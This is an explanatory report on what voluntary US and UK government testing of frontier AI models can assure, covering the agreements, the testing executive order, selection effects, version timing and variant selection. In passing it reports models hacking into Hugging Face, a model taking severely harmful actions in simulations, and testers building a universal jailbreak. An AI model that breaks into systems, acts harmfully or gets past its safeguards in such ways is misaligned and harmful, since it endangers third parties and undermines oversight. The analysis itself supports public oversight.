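# What Voluntary Government Testing of AI Models Can and Cannot Assure

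## How governments test AI models by agreement

In voluntary government testing, a public body examines an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer has agreed to submit. This is the main way the US and British governments get to see the most capable models before the public can use them. The testers look mostly for abilities that affect national security, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers decide what to submit, and the testers cannot order changes to it. What can the public conclude from such a test?

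Ideally, testing would give the public assurance, meaning justified confidence, based on evidence others can rely on, that a model is acceptably safe. Whether it does depends partly on how the model came to the tester. Suppose a used-car dealer with thirty cars asks an independent mechanic to inspect three. The mechanic is honest and competent, finds no faults and says so in writing. Someone who buys one of those three has some assurance, at least about the faults the mechanic looked for and the car's condition that day. Someone who buys one of the other twenty-seven has almost none, and could be worse off than with no reports at all if the three clean ones lead them to believe that the dealer sells sound cars. The dealer knew which cars ran well and picked those. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when what gets tested differs systematically from what does not. A better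 mechanic would not remove it, because they would still see only the cars the dealer picked.

### The American and British testers

The American testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). President Donald Trump had by then ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). CAISI is a small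 office that receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, were announced in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, writes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements were to give NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest ways the two companies could make their models safer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements made no provision for telling the public about the tests and did not include every company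 building models at or near the most capable level at the time.

On May 5, 2026, NIST announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It also said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the administration's policy. NIST described CAISI as the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, joint research and the development of good practice for commercial AI systems. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The figure appears to include assessments made after release as well as pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model before its developer releases it to the public. NIST did not break down the total by developer, so it is evidence of CAISI's experience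 but gives little indication of how much of any one company's output CAISI has seen.

CAISI can test some models without the developer's consent. Before the May agreements, it examined a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and judged it weaker than its rivals in accuracy, security and cost, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a government can test them however it likes after release. The leading American companies keep their strongest models on computers they control, so a government can test those models before release only if the developer gives it access.

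In late June 2026, Meta was the only major US developer still outside the arrangement, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cited the New York Times. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) described the White House urging Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others had. Meta's staff were due to attend a White House meeting about voluntary testing on August 4, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026). It is unclear whether Meta or any other developer has since signed an agreement with CAISI.

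On September 29, 2026, the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump, alongside leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. The signatories promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Because these promises are about companies checking themselves and hiring others to check them, signing the accord does not show that a company lets a government test its models.

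The British body is a few months older than CAISI and much better funded. The UK government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. UK AISI is a research organization within the government's science and technology department. It tests models for dangerous abilities, studies how well safeguards hold, and has no regulatory powers. Like CAISI, it depends on developers' consent for access to unreleased models. Because most of these developers are American, its access also depends to some degree on the US government. In October 2026, The Straits Times reported that the US government had dropped a request that developers stop sharing new models with UK AISI before release (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

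### One evaluation, from agreement to release

An evaluation starts with an agreement between the company and the testing body, made long before any test. The agreement covers models that do not exist yet. It establishes in general terms that the government may examine the company's models before and after release, and that the two sides will exchange information and do research together. NIST describes the 2026 agreements as flexible enough to keep up with rapid changes in the technology. The two sides therefore still have to settle many details for each model.

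Next, the developer tells the testers about a model that is in training or nearly finished and offers it for testing. Voluntary testing differs most from the inspection of ordinary goods at this step. A car inspector can buy a car from a showroom, but an unreleased AI model is a file on its developer's computers, and outsiders may not know it exists.

The developer then arranges access, and what the testers can learn depends on the kind of access they get. A publicly released model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters block others. If a tester asks for help with a cyberattack and is refused, the tester learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether the model could have helped. That underlying ability matters because users sometimes find ways around safeguards. Developers therefore "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to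 NIST. These versions let testers see what a model can do, but measuring how well the released product's refusals and filters work requires a separate test with the safeguards on. The agreements also allow work in classified environments, where testers can use questions and data too sensitive for an ordinary office network.

In a typical test of hacking ability, the evaluators give the model a practice network with known weaknesses and record how far it gets. Much of the work is elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through better prompts, added tools and repeated tries. A model that fails once may succeed on the tenth attempt or with the right software, and the evaluators have to find that out before a determined attacker does. Specialists from other parts of the government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group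 of experts that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security.

After the tests, the testers tell the developer what they found. According to NIST, the agreements are meant to support information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding within government of what AI can do and how the US compares with its competitors. NIST does not list a public verdict on each model as a purpose. An evaluation can therefore meet all its organizers' goals, by alerting officials to a new ability or leading an engineer to fix a flaw, without giving the public any evidence it could rely on.

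Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. It may fix the problems the testers found, postpone the launch, or go ahead as planned. The Associated Press, in the ABC News report, contrasts this with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose researchers crash cars, share the results with the public and set national safety standards. CAISI also runs tests, but it sets no standard that a model must meet before it goes on sale.

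### What Executive Order 14409 provides

On June 2, 2026, Trump added a second voluntary arrangement to CAISI's agreements by signing Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Executive orders instruct federal agencies, and this one places no duty on AI developers. In Section 3, "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", Trump gave the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to set up a testing scheme. The Secretary of War acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Secretary of Homeland Security acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, has only a consulting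 role. The section does not mention CAISI.

Under paragraph (a), the officials must first set up a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. The officials must also settle how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director is to set this threshold in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

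The order does not give a figure for the threshold or describe the tasks. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order left the term "covered frontier model" undefined. The scheme is also narrower than CAISI's agreements, which cover national security risks in general. A model with worrying capabilities in biology but only modest hacking skills would fall outside the category.

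Paragraph (b) calls for a voluntary framework, designed with developers. Under it, developers "would be able to" ask the government to determine whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. They could also give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Developers could work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The government's access would be subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

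The order's second provision covers government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. Summaries often misdescribe this as a 30-day review before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that gave access for two days would still be within the wording. The period also ends when the model goes to trusted partners, for which the Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. Section 3 sets no interval between that release and the public one, and it does not require a second review of changes the developer makes in between. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

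Under paragraph (c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and Section 5 of the order preserves the powers agencies already have under other statutes. One such power is export control, which the government used that same month to make Anthropic suspend access to its most advanced models.

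### The case for weak assurance, and the reply

The Congressional Research Service warned that the order's voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. A broader argument, which also applies to CAISI and UK AISI, is that a clean result from voluntary testing gives the public only weak assurance. This argument rests on four claims.

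1. Developers choose the model. A company can submit one model and hold back another, or stay out altogether, so the tested models may differ systematically from the untested ones.
2. Developers choose the version and the timing. The testers may examine a snapshot, one saved state of a model during its development, which can differ from the version that the public later gets. They may also receive it too late to test it well.
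3. Nothing compels action on the findings. A developer that learns of a serious problem may release the model anyway.
4. Access rests on goodwill. A company that can withdraw its cooperation, or a government that can discourage it, has a hold over the testers, who may grow cautious about what they ask for and what they report.

The claims limit what testing can assure in different ways. If only the first were true, a clean result would still be good evidence about the model that the government tested, just as the mechanic's report is good evidence about the three cars. The second weakens the evidence even about that model. The third matters most when a result is not clean, because a model that a government tested before release did not necessarily pass. The fourth affects every evaluation, because it concerns how freely the testers can work.

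Defenders of voluntary testing can grant much of this and still prefer it to a legal duty to submit models, for two reasons. The first is that voluntary access builds expertise. Officials learn by testing frontier models with help from the engineers who built them, and a government that waited for a statute would start with far less practice. Industry already values CAISI's expertise. According to Nextgov/FCW, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the May agreements because CAISI has the expertise to evaluate frontier models with companies, and he called it the right place to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis".

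The second part of the reply is that voluntary access builds trust. A developer that expects help from the testers and fears no penalty may show them things it would keep from a regulator, such as an unfinished model, a copy without safeguards, or an awkward result from its own tests. A legal duty could cover every company and still get less from each if lawyers decided what the engineers could hand over. This trust between developer and tester is different from the public's trust in the product, which Microsoft's Natasha Crampton had in mind when she called rigorous testing "essential to building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems", in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The reply holds only if trust between developer and tester leads to franker disclosure than a law would.

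## Which developers take part and which models they submit

Under voluntary testing, developers choose whether to work with government testers and which models to submit. These choices determine coverage, the share of dangerous models that reach the testers. Nobody can calculate that share because nobody has a list of the dangerous models. The nearest substitutes are a count of the developers that have signed agreements and a list of the models publicly linked to a government test.

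### Reasons to join and reasons to stay out

The most direct benefit of joining is help from government testers, who can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a company's own staff rarely have. Federal funds pay for their work. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the company's agreements with CAISI and UK AISI partly as a way to get such help. Microsoft writes that no organization can meet the challenges of testing alone, and that joint work can strengthen safeguards and make evaluations more reliable.

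Joining can also improve a company's reputation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. The law firm Taft advised developers in its briefing *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that participation in the order's scheme "may become an industry norm". Staying out attracts attention once most companies have signed. By June 2026, Stanciuc was calling Meta "the last holdout".

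The prospect of government contracts may also motivate companies to take part. The Secretary of War helps run the order's testing scheme, and a company that hopes to sell AI to the military has reason to stay on good terms with the Department of War. This motive is an inference from the companies' position, since a company would gain little by announcing it.

The prospect of stricter law can make developers either more or less willing to take part. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, argued that the long-term choice is between careful regulation now and "indiscriminate and panicked" regulation later. A developer that agrees with them has reason to help a voluntary scheme succeed. But they also described the worry that voluntary review could become licensing in all but name. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, reportedly raised this worry with Trump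 in May 2026. A developer that shares it may see each agreement as a step toward the rules it wants to avoid.

The most obvious drawback of taking part is delay. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that "a lab that participates ships later than one that doesn't", referring to a draft of the order that allowed 90 days for review. The signed version allows up to 30 days, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* noted. Frazier and Rozenshtein also questioned whether CAISI had the resources for a long queue. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, if every developer had submitted its model for the full period, testers would have had about six models under review at any time with 90-day reviews, and about two with 30-day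 reviews.

If every leading company delays its releases for testing, none loses its place, but a company that stays out while the others wait gains a lead. Companies are therefore most tempted to leave when nearly all their rivals have joined, which is also when leaving does the most harm to their reputations.

Developers that take part also risk leaks, a concern that the order's rules on confidentiality and insider risk address. A leak could give a rival valuable secrets, and a leaked model with its safeguards removed could give an attacker a dangerous tool.

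A developer may also fear what the tests will find. A bad result can postpone a launch, and plaintiffs can later use it as evidence that the company knew about a problem. Publication would also embarrass the company, though CAISI may soon stop publishing results. In a June letter, Republican senator Ted Budd cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If CAISI keeps results private, companies risk less by joining but also gain less, because a clean result does little for a company's reputation if nobody sees it.

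### Participation in late 2026

Of the six companies that press reports treat as the major US developers, only Meta is not known to have an agreement with CAISI. The six do not include Amazon or Nvidia, which also build large models and were not among the five companies whose agreements NIST had announced by May 2026.

The White House accord of September 2026 has a different membership. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists Meta and Nvidia among the six signatories but not Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, but they set no date by which the auditors must finish. The public may eventually learn something from private audits about companies that have no testing agreement,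 but it has learned nothing from them so far.

An agreement shows that a company is willing to have its models tested but gives little information about which ones the government has seen. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) is the fullest public account for the summer of 2026, and it links four models from three developers to some form of government review.

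| Developer | Agreement with CAISI | Models in Forlini's account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Since August 2024, later renegotiated | GPT-5.6, before its release on July 9 |
| Anthropic | Since August 2024, later renegotiated | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the government restricted them in June |
| Google DeepMind | Since May 2026 | 3.5 Flash Cyber, before its release |
| Microsoft | Since May 2026 | None |
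| xAI | Since May 2026 | None |
| Meta | None in late June 2026; later position unclear | None |

Even these four cases are not equally good evidence of voluntary testing. Google said it gave the government access to 3.5 Flash Cyber before release. Forlini reports that the government "worked closely" with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched, which suggests testing but doesn't describe any. The government also reviewed Anthropic's two models, but they are poor examples of a developer choosing what to submit, because the government first used export controls to take them off the market and then worked with the company on their security.

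The official record does not fill the gaps. NIST's count of CAISI's evaluations dates from early May, before the events in Forlini's account, and does not include the models' names. There is also no public list of the companies that use the executive order's framework. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic sent people to the August meeting to review a draft, but attending did not commit them to submit anything.

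A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, risks and tests, can also confirm that a government body tested the model. But the developer writes the card and decides how much to say about outside testers. If a card does not mention government testing, perhaps no test took place, or perhaps the developer left it out.

### Models that can miss testing altogether

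Some models never go on sale, and a company may use them only for its own work, such as writing software or running experiments. The order's scheme counts its 30 days back from a release to trusted partners, so a model that nobody outside the company will receive has no date to count from. CAISI's agreements are more flexible, and its evaluations have included unreleased models. However, NIST did not say whether the companies meant to release those models or keep them for internal use.

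A model that a company keeps internal can still cause harm. According to Forlini, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had done the same three times. Whether or not those models had been released, an AI system needs only a network connection to break into someone else's computers.

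Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing risk, including the risk from models they deploy internally, with fines of up to $1 million for companies that violate their own plans. They add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law does not require developers to submit their models for government testing.

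Labels create another gap, because the Congressional Research Service described the 2024 agreements as covering each company's "major new models", which leaves room to argue about what counts as major or new. A version number reveals little about either, as a release by Meta, which had no such agreement, shows. The name Muse Spark 1.1, released in July 2026, suggests a small revision, but Meta claimed that the model surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* records that the new version also replaced its predecessor in the company's assistant and that Meta opened it to outside developers.

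A change in how a model runs can matter as much as a new version. Muse Spark Contemplating is a variant that reasons more before it answers. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that the extra reasoning improved performance on dual-use tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful applications) in chemistry and biology. Meta ran only a subset of its evaluations on the variant. It kept the "high risk" rating it had given the original model without safeguards, checked that the safeguards still worked, and judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. Limited retesting can be sensible, because companies change their models constantly and repeating every test each time would waste effort on differences that do not matter. But the company decides which differences matter, and an outside tester that is told only about "major" models has no chance to challenge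 that decision.

An "experimental" label, which Google used when it first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, can have the same effect if the developer takes it to mean that the model is not yet a proper release. The executive order avoids this problem in principle by defining a covered model by its measured cyber ability, but the developer still has to ask for the measurement. Companies' own published safety policies leave similar room for choice. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and most policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development.

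A developer that has no agreement with the government does not have to show it any models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on the same day, July 9, 2026. The government had worked with OpenAI before the launch, but no public record shows that it had examined Meta's model.

Meta's models were still tested. The company published its own assessments and hired a private evaluator, Irregular, which described its work in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular gave the original Muse Spark two sets of hacking problems, one of long, multi-stage scenarios and the other of short, separate tasks. A private firm can do this kind of testing well, but it usually lacks the classified information that government specialists have, and it depends on the developer for business.

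### Testing open-weight models without consent

A government can test some models whether or not the developer agrees to take part. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, anyone with enough computing power can download the model, run it in private, alter it and remove its safeguards. The company cannot choose which version is tested or when, and it cannot withdraw access from a tester whose report it dislikes.

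CAISI has used this freedom on DeepSeek's models at least twice. Budd's letter cites a NIST announcement from September 30, 2025, that reported "shortcomings and risks" in DeepSeek's models, and another from May 1, 2026, about the company's V4 Pro. Budd praised CAISI for publicizing security weaknesses in the Chinese models and comparing them with American ones, and he asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing.

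These tests avoid the selection effect that comes from developers choosing what to submit. CAISI chooses instead, and it may well pick the models that worry officials most or matter most in the competition with China. The timing is worse for safety, because CAISI can test these models only after they are published, when users already have copies that nobody can recall.

Reports on open-weight models can mislead readers who compare countries or companies. CAISI can publish a serious flaw it finds in a DeepSeek model without DeepSeek's consent, but under the agreement, a flaw it finds in an unreleased American model is mainly information for the developer and the government. The public would then read about flaws in Chinese models and hear little about those in American ones, even if the two had equally many. CAISI can still compare an American and a Chinese model fairly on specific tasks by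 giving both models those tasks in a single evaluation.

Testing an open-weight model without safeguards shows what a capable user can obtain, since that user can remove the safeguards too. For a closed model, which customers reach only through the company's computers, the same test shows what would happen if the safeguards failed. Muse Spark 1.1 is a closed model for outside developers, because Meta offers it to them through an online interface. CAISI could test it as a customer would, but would need Meta's help to test it without safeguards.

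### How companies kept an earlier promise

The best evidence about what AI companies do after making a voluntary promise comes from the eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming) and to work toward sharing information about risks with governments.

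In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a company a point only if those documents showed that it had done what the indicator required. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

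The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, and Apple came last with 13%. Eight of the sixteen companies earned the point for external red-teaming, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming that covered every kind of risk named in the commitment.

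Even fewer companies shared information with the government beyond what they told the public. Wang and colleagues gave that point to two of the sixteen, again OpenAI and Anthropic, because both had signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute assess their models. By the same standard, Google and Microsoft would have earned the point after signing in May 2026, bringing the total to four. The other twelve include several companies that mostly build products on other firms' models, so the count understates participation among the leading developers. Still, it shows that companies can sign a commitment without taking the action the government hoped for.

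A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence of what they did, and some had good reason to withhold it, particularly evidence of how they protected their models from theft. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and their scores are best read as a measure of how much the public could verify. A high score also doesn't show that a promise changed what a company did, since a company that red-teamed its models might have done so without promising the White House it would.

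The wording of the commitments also changed as more companies joined. In July 2023 they applied to models more powerful than any then on the market. In September the White House changed the threshold to the same company's best existing model. Under either version, a company could release a model just below the threshold and the commitments would not cover it. The phrase "major new models" creates the same problem for government testing.

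### Whether developers offer their safest models

Developers may submit the models they are unsure about, whereas the used-car comparison assumes that they, like the dealer, submit what they expect to pass. A developer that is unsure whether its new model could help someone make a weapon has most to gain from expert help with that model, and little to gain from sending the experts one it already knows to be harmless. NIST's remark that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards is consistent with this, because a company that cared only about a clean result would be unlikely to volunteer the version most likely to produce an alarming one. Google's decision to give officials early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber is also consistent with it, since hacking ability is one of the main things the testers look for.

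If developers usually submit their most worrying models, a clean result would be more reassuring than the dealer's three reports, because the models they held back would probably be safer than the ones that passed. But a run of bad results would make the industry's models look more dangerous than they are on average.

The choice of whether to join may have the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed the White House commitments first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. They suspected that the early group's practices already matched the commitments more closely. If testing agreements attract companies in the same way, careful companies will join first and could submit their most dangerous models, while the least careful companies stay out and submit nothing.

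Which models a company submits may also depend on the kind of risk. A company may welcome government help testing for biological weapons risks, a subject on which it has few experts, but still hold back a model with a flaw that would embarrass it or delay a profitable launch.

Researchers could settle much of this if they had a list of every model that a company released or used internally over some period, a record of which ones it submitted, and a common measure of how capable and how well protected each one was. They could measure the released models themselves if companies disclosed which ones the government had tested before release, but only the companies have the information about internal models. The four models in Forlini's account are too few to show whether submitted models differ from the others in a consistent direction, especially since two of them came under review after the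 government had taken them off the market.

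## Which version is tested, when, and with what access

A developer that submits its most worrying model still decides when the testers get it and in what form. Suppose a company plans to launch a model on June 30. If it hands over a snapshot in April, the testers have about two months to look for dangerous abilities, and the engineers have time to fix what the testers find. But training continues, and the launched model may be able to do things that the snapshot could not. If the company instead hands over the final version in the last week of June, the testers examine the model that will launch but have only a few days. By then the company has announced a date and made plans with customers, so acting on a serious finding would be expensive.

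A developer can reduce this trade-off by submitting a model twice, first an early snapshot for the long tests and then the final version for a short check. The check works best if the developer tells the testers what changed in between, because they can then repeat the tests those changes are most likely to affect.

### How a model can change after a test

Developers save snapshots of a model throughout training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports evaluations of the final snapshots unless it notes otherwise. Anthropic chose those snapshots for its own report, and an outside tester may have worked with an earlier one.

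The public has little data on how much two snapshots of one model differ, but successive releases give a rough idea of how fast behavior can shift. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in one of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, while Mythos 5.1, which followed about three months later, did so in about 30%. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behavior, and two releases probably differ more than two late snapshots of the same model. Still, a tester who had seen only Mythos 5 would have overestimated how often its successor took severely harmful actions in this simulation.

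A model can also become more capable without further training. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and users or developers can often set how much of this work the model does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore reports a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company measures capabilities at the maximum setting, to find the upper limit, and measures matters such as disallowed content at the lowest setting, which covers the vast majority of use. Both choices are reasonable, but someone who reads that a government test found nothing, and doesn't know which setting it used, can't tell whether the model was tested at its most capable.

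OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro as separate products, but they use the same underlying model. Pro runs extra computation in parallel when it answers. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks. OpenAI therefore decides which results carry over, as Meta did in its partial retesting of Muse Spark Contemplating.

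Tools have a similar effect. Developers often wrap a model in a scaffold, software that lets it run code, search the web, keep notes and try again after a failure. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scaffold can significantly affect performance even when the model stays the same. A company can add a better scaffold the week after a test ends, and so can an outsider with access to the model.

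Safeguards change too, sometimes because of what the testers found. When UK AISI examined GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works across a whole class of requests. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reported. OpenAI updated its safeguards in response. Prompting such changes is a large part of the point of testing early. However, a configuration issue prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

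Developers also keep updating models after release, usually under the same name. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and updated it in August. Its cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 give a sense of how far a released model's scores can move, because both report how GPT-5.5 handled a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The share of its responses on violent illegal behavior that stayed within OpenAI's rules fell from 97.9% in the April card to 94.0% in the July card, so the failure rate nearly tripled. The score for self-harm fell from 95.9% to 91.7%, while that for the main category of sexual content rose from 92.5% to 94.4%.

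These differences have several possible causes. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures come from the latest version of each older model and that the tests vary somewhat. The April card lists the model as "gpt-5.5" and the July card as "gpt-5.5-thinking", so a different setting may have contributed. But if updates account for even half of the change, an April test would have been a poor guide to how the model people were using in July performed on these points.

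### Which versions government testers received

Public information about the exact versions that governments tested is patchy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that it worked with the US and UK institutes and with private evaluators. It cited the system card for its o3 model as an example of where it reports their findings. OpenAI does this "where possible and relevant", so it decides how much the public learns. A year later, the GPT-5.6 card had separate sections on UK AISI's tests of the model's alignment, its safeguards, and how easily an observer could monitor its behavior.

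Anthropic's September 2026 card describes outside testing in general terms. Evaluators may get a version of the model trained to avoid causing harm, a version without that training, or both. This suggests that some testers could compare the model's underlying abilities with its trained behavior. The card does not specify how close either version was to the final snapshot.

UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 but received no version of Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Any British evidence about Mythos 5 therefore described the predecessor of the released model. The 80% and 30% figures suggest that a predecessor can be a poor guide to a new model even when the version number rises by only 0.1.

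CAISI's testing is harder to describe. NIST has confirmed that developers frequently hand over models with reduced safeguards, so the public knows which safeguards were missing but not how far training had progressed. Publishing a date and a snapshot identifier for each test would make that clear without revealing anything about the results.

### Choosing among variants

Near the end of development, a company usually has to choose among several candidate versions of a model, each a little better at some things and worse at others. If it chooses after seeing how each scored on a test, the winning score tends to overstate how good the model is, even if the company is honest. Every score is partly luck, so the version with the highest score is likely to be a good one that also had good luck, and that luck will not carry over to the next test.

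*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns millions of these votes into a score for each model, on the assumption that each score is a fair, single measurement. Singh and colleagues found that the site let a few favored developers test many variants in private and publish only the score they liked. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Counting the site's separate ranking for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43.

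They also showed mathematically that publishing the best of several scores violates the method's assumption. If a developer tests two or more variants and the scores vary at all by chance, the highest score will be higher on average than the score from a single submission. The gap grows as the developer tests more variants.

To measure the effect in practice, the researchers first submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site that they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17. A developer free to publish only the higher score would have gained four places without improving the model.

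They then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates for release in the developer's internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The gap probably reflects both a real difference and luck, since the margins of error overlap. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which develops the Aya models and competes in the ranking, and they disclosed this in the paper. Their experiment with identical copies is hard to dispute on those grounds, because anyone with access to the site could repeat it.

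The study concerns a public ranking of how much people like a model's answers, not safety tests, so its numbers don't apply to testing by CAISI or UK AISI. The same mechanism applies in reverse to tests of dangerous abilities, where a developer that wants a clean result would prefer the variant with the lowest score. A variant could score low partly by luck, so the more variants the developer tests, the more likely it is that at least one passes.

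Safety testing can still work when a company chooses among variants. If a government tests five candidates and the company releases the one that really is safest, the testing has served its purpose. Testers can reduce the effect of luck by running a fresh set of questions on the chosen version before release, because a variant that passed the first set by chance has no advantage on the second. Problems arise when the company shows testers one variant and releases another, or reports only one of several results. Singh and colleagues found that the first was also possible on Chatbot Arena, because the site did not guarantee that the version it ranked was the one customers could use.

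### Gemini 2.5 Pro and testing after release

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 is the best-documented case of a government tester receiving a major model too late to affect its launch. Google released the model on March 25 without a safety report, and said that it led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". TIME reported that within days Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

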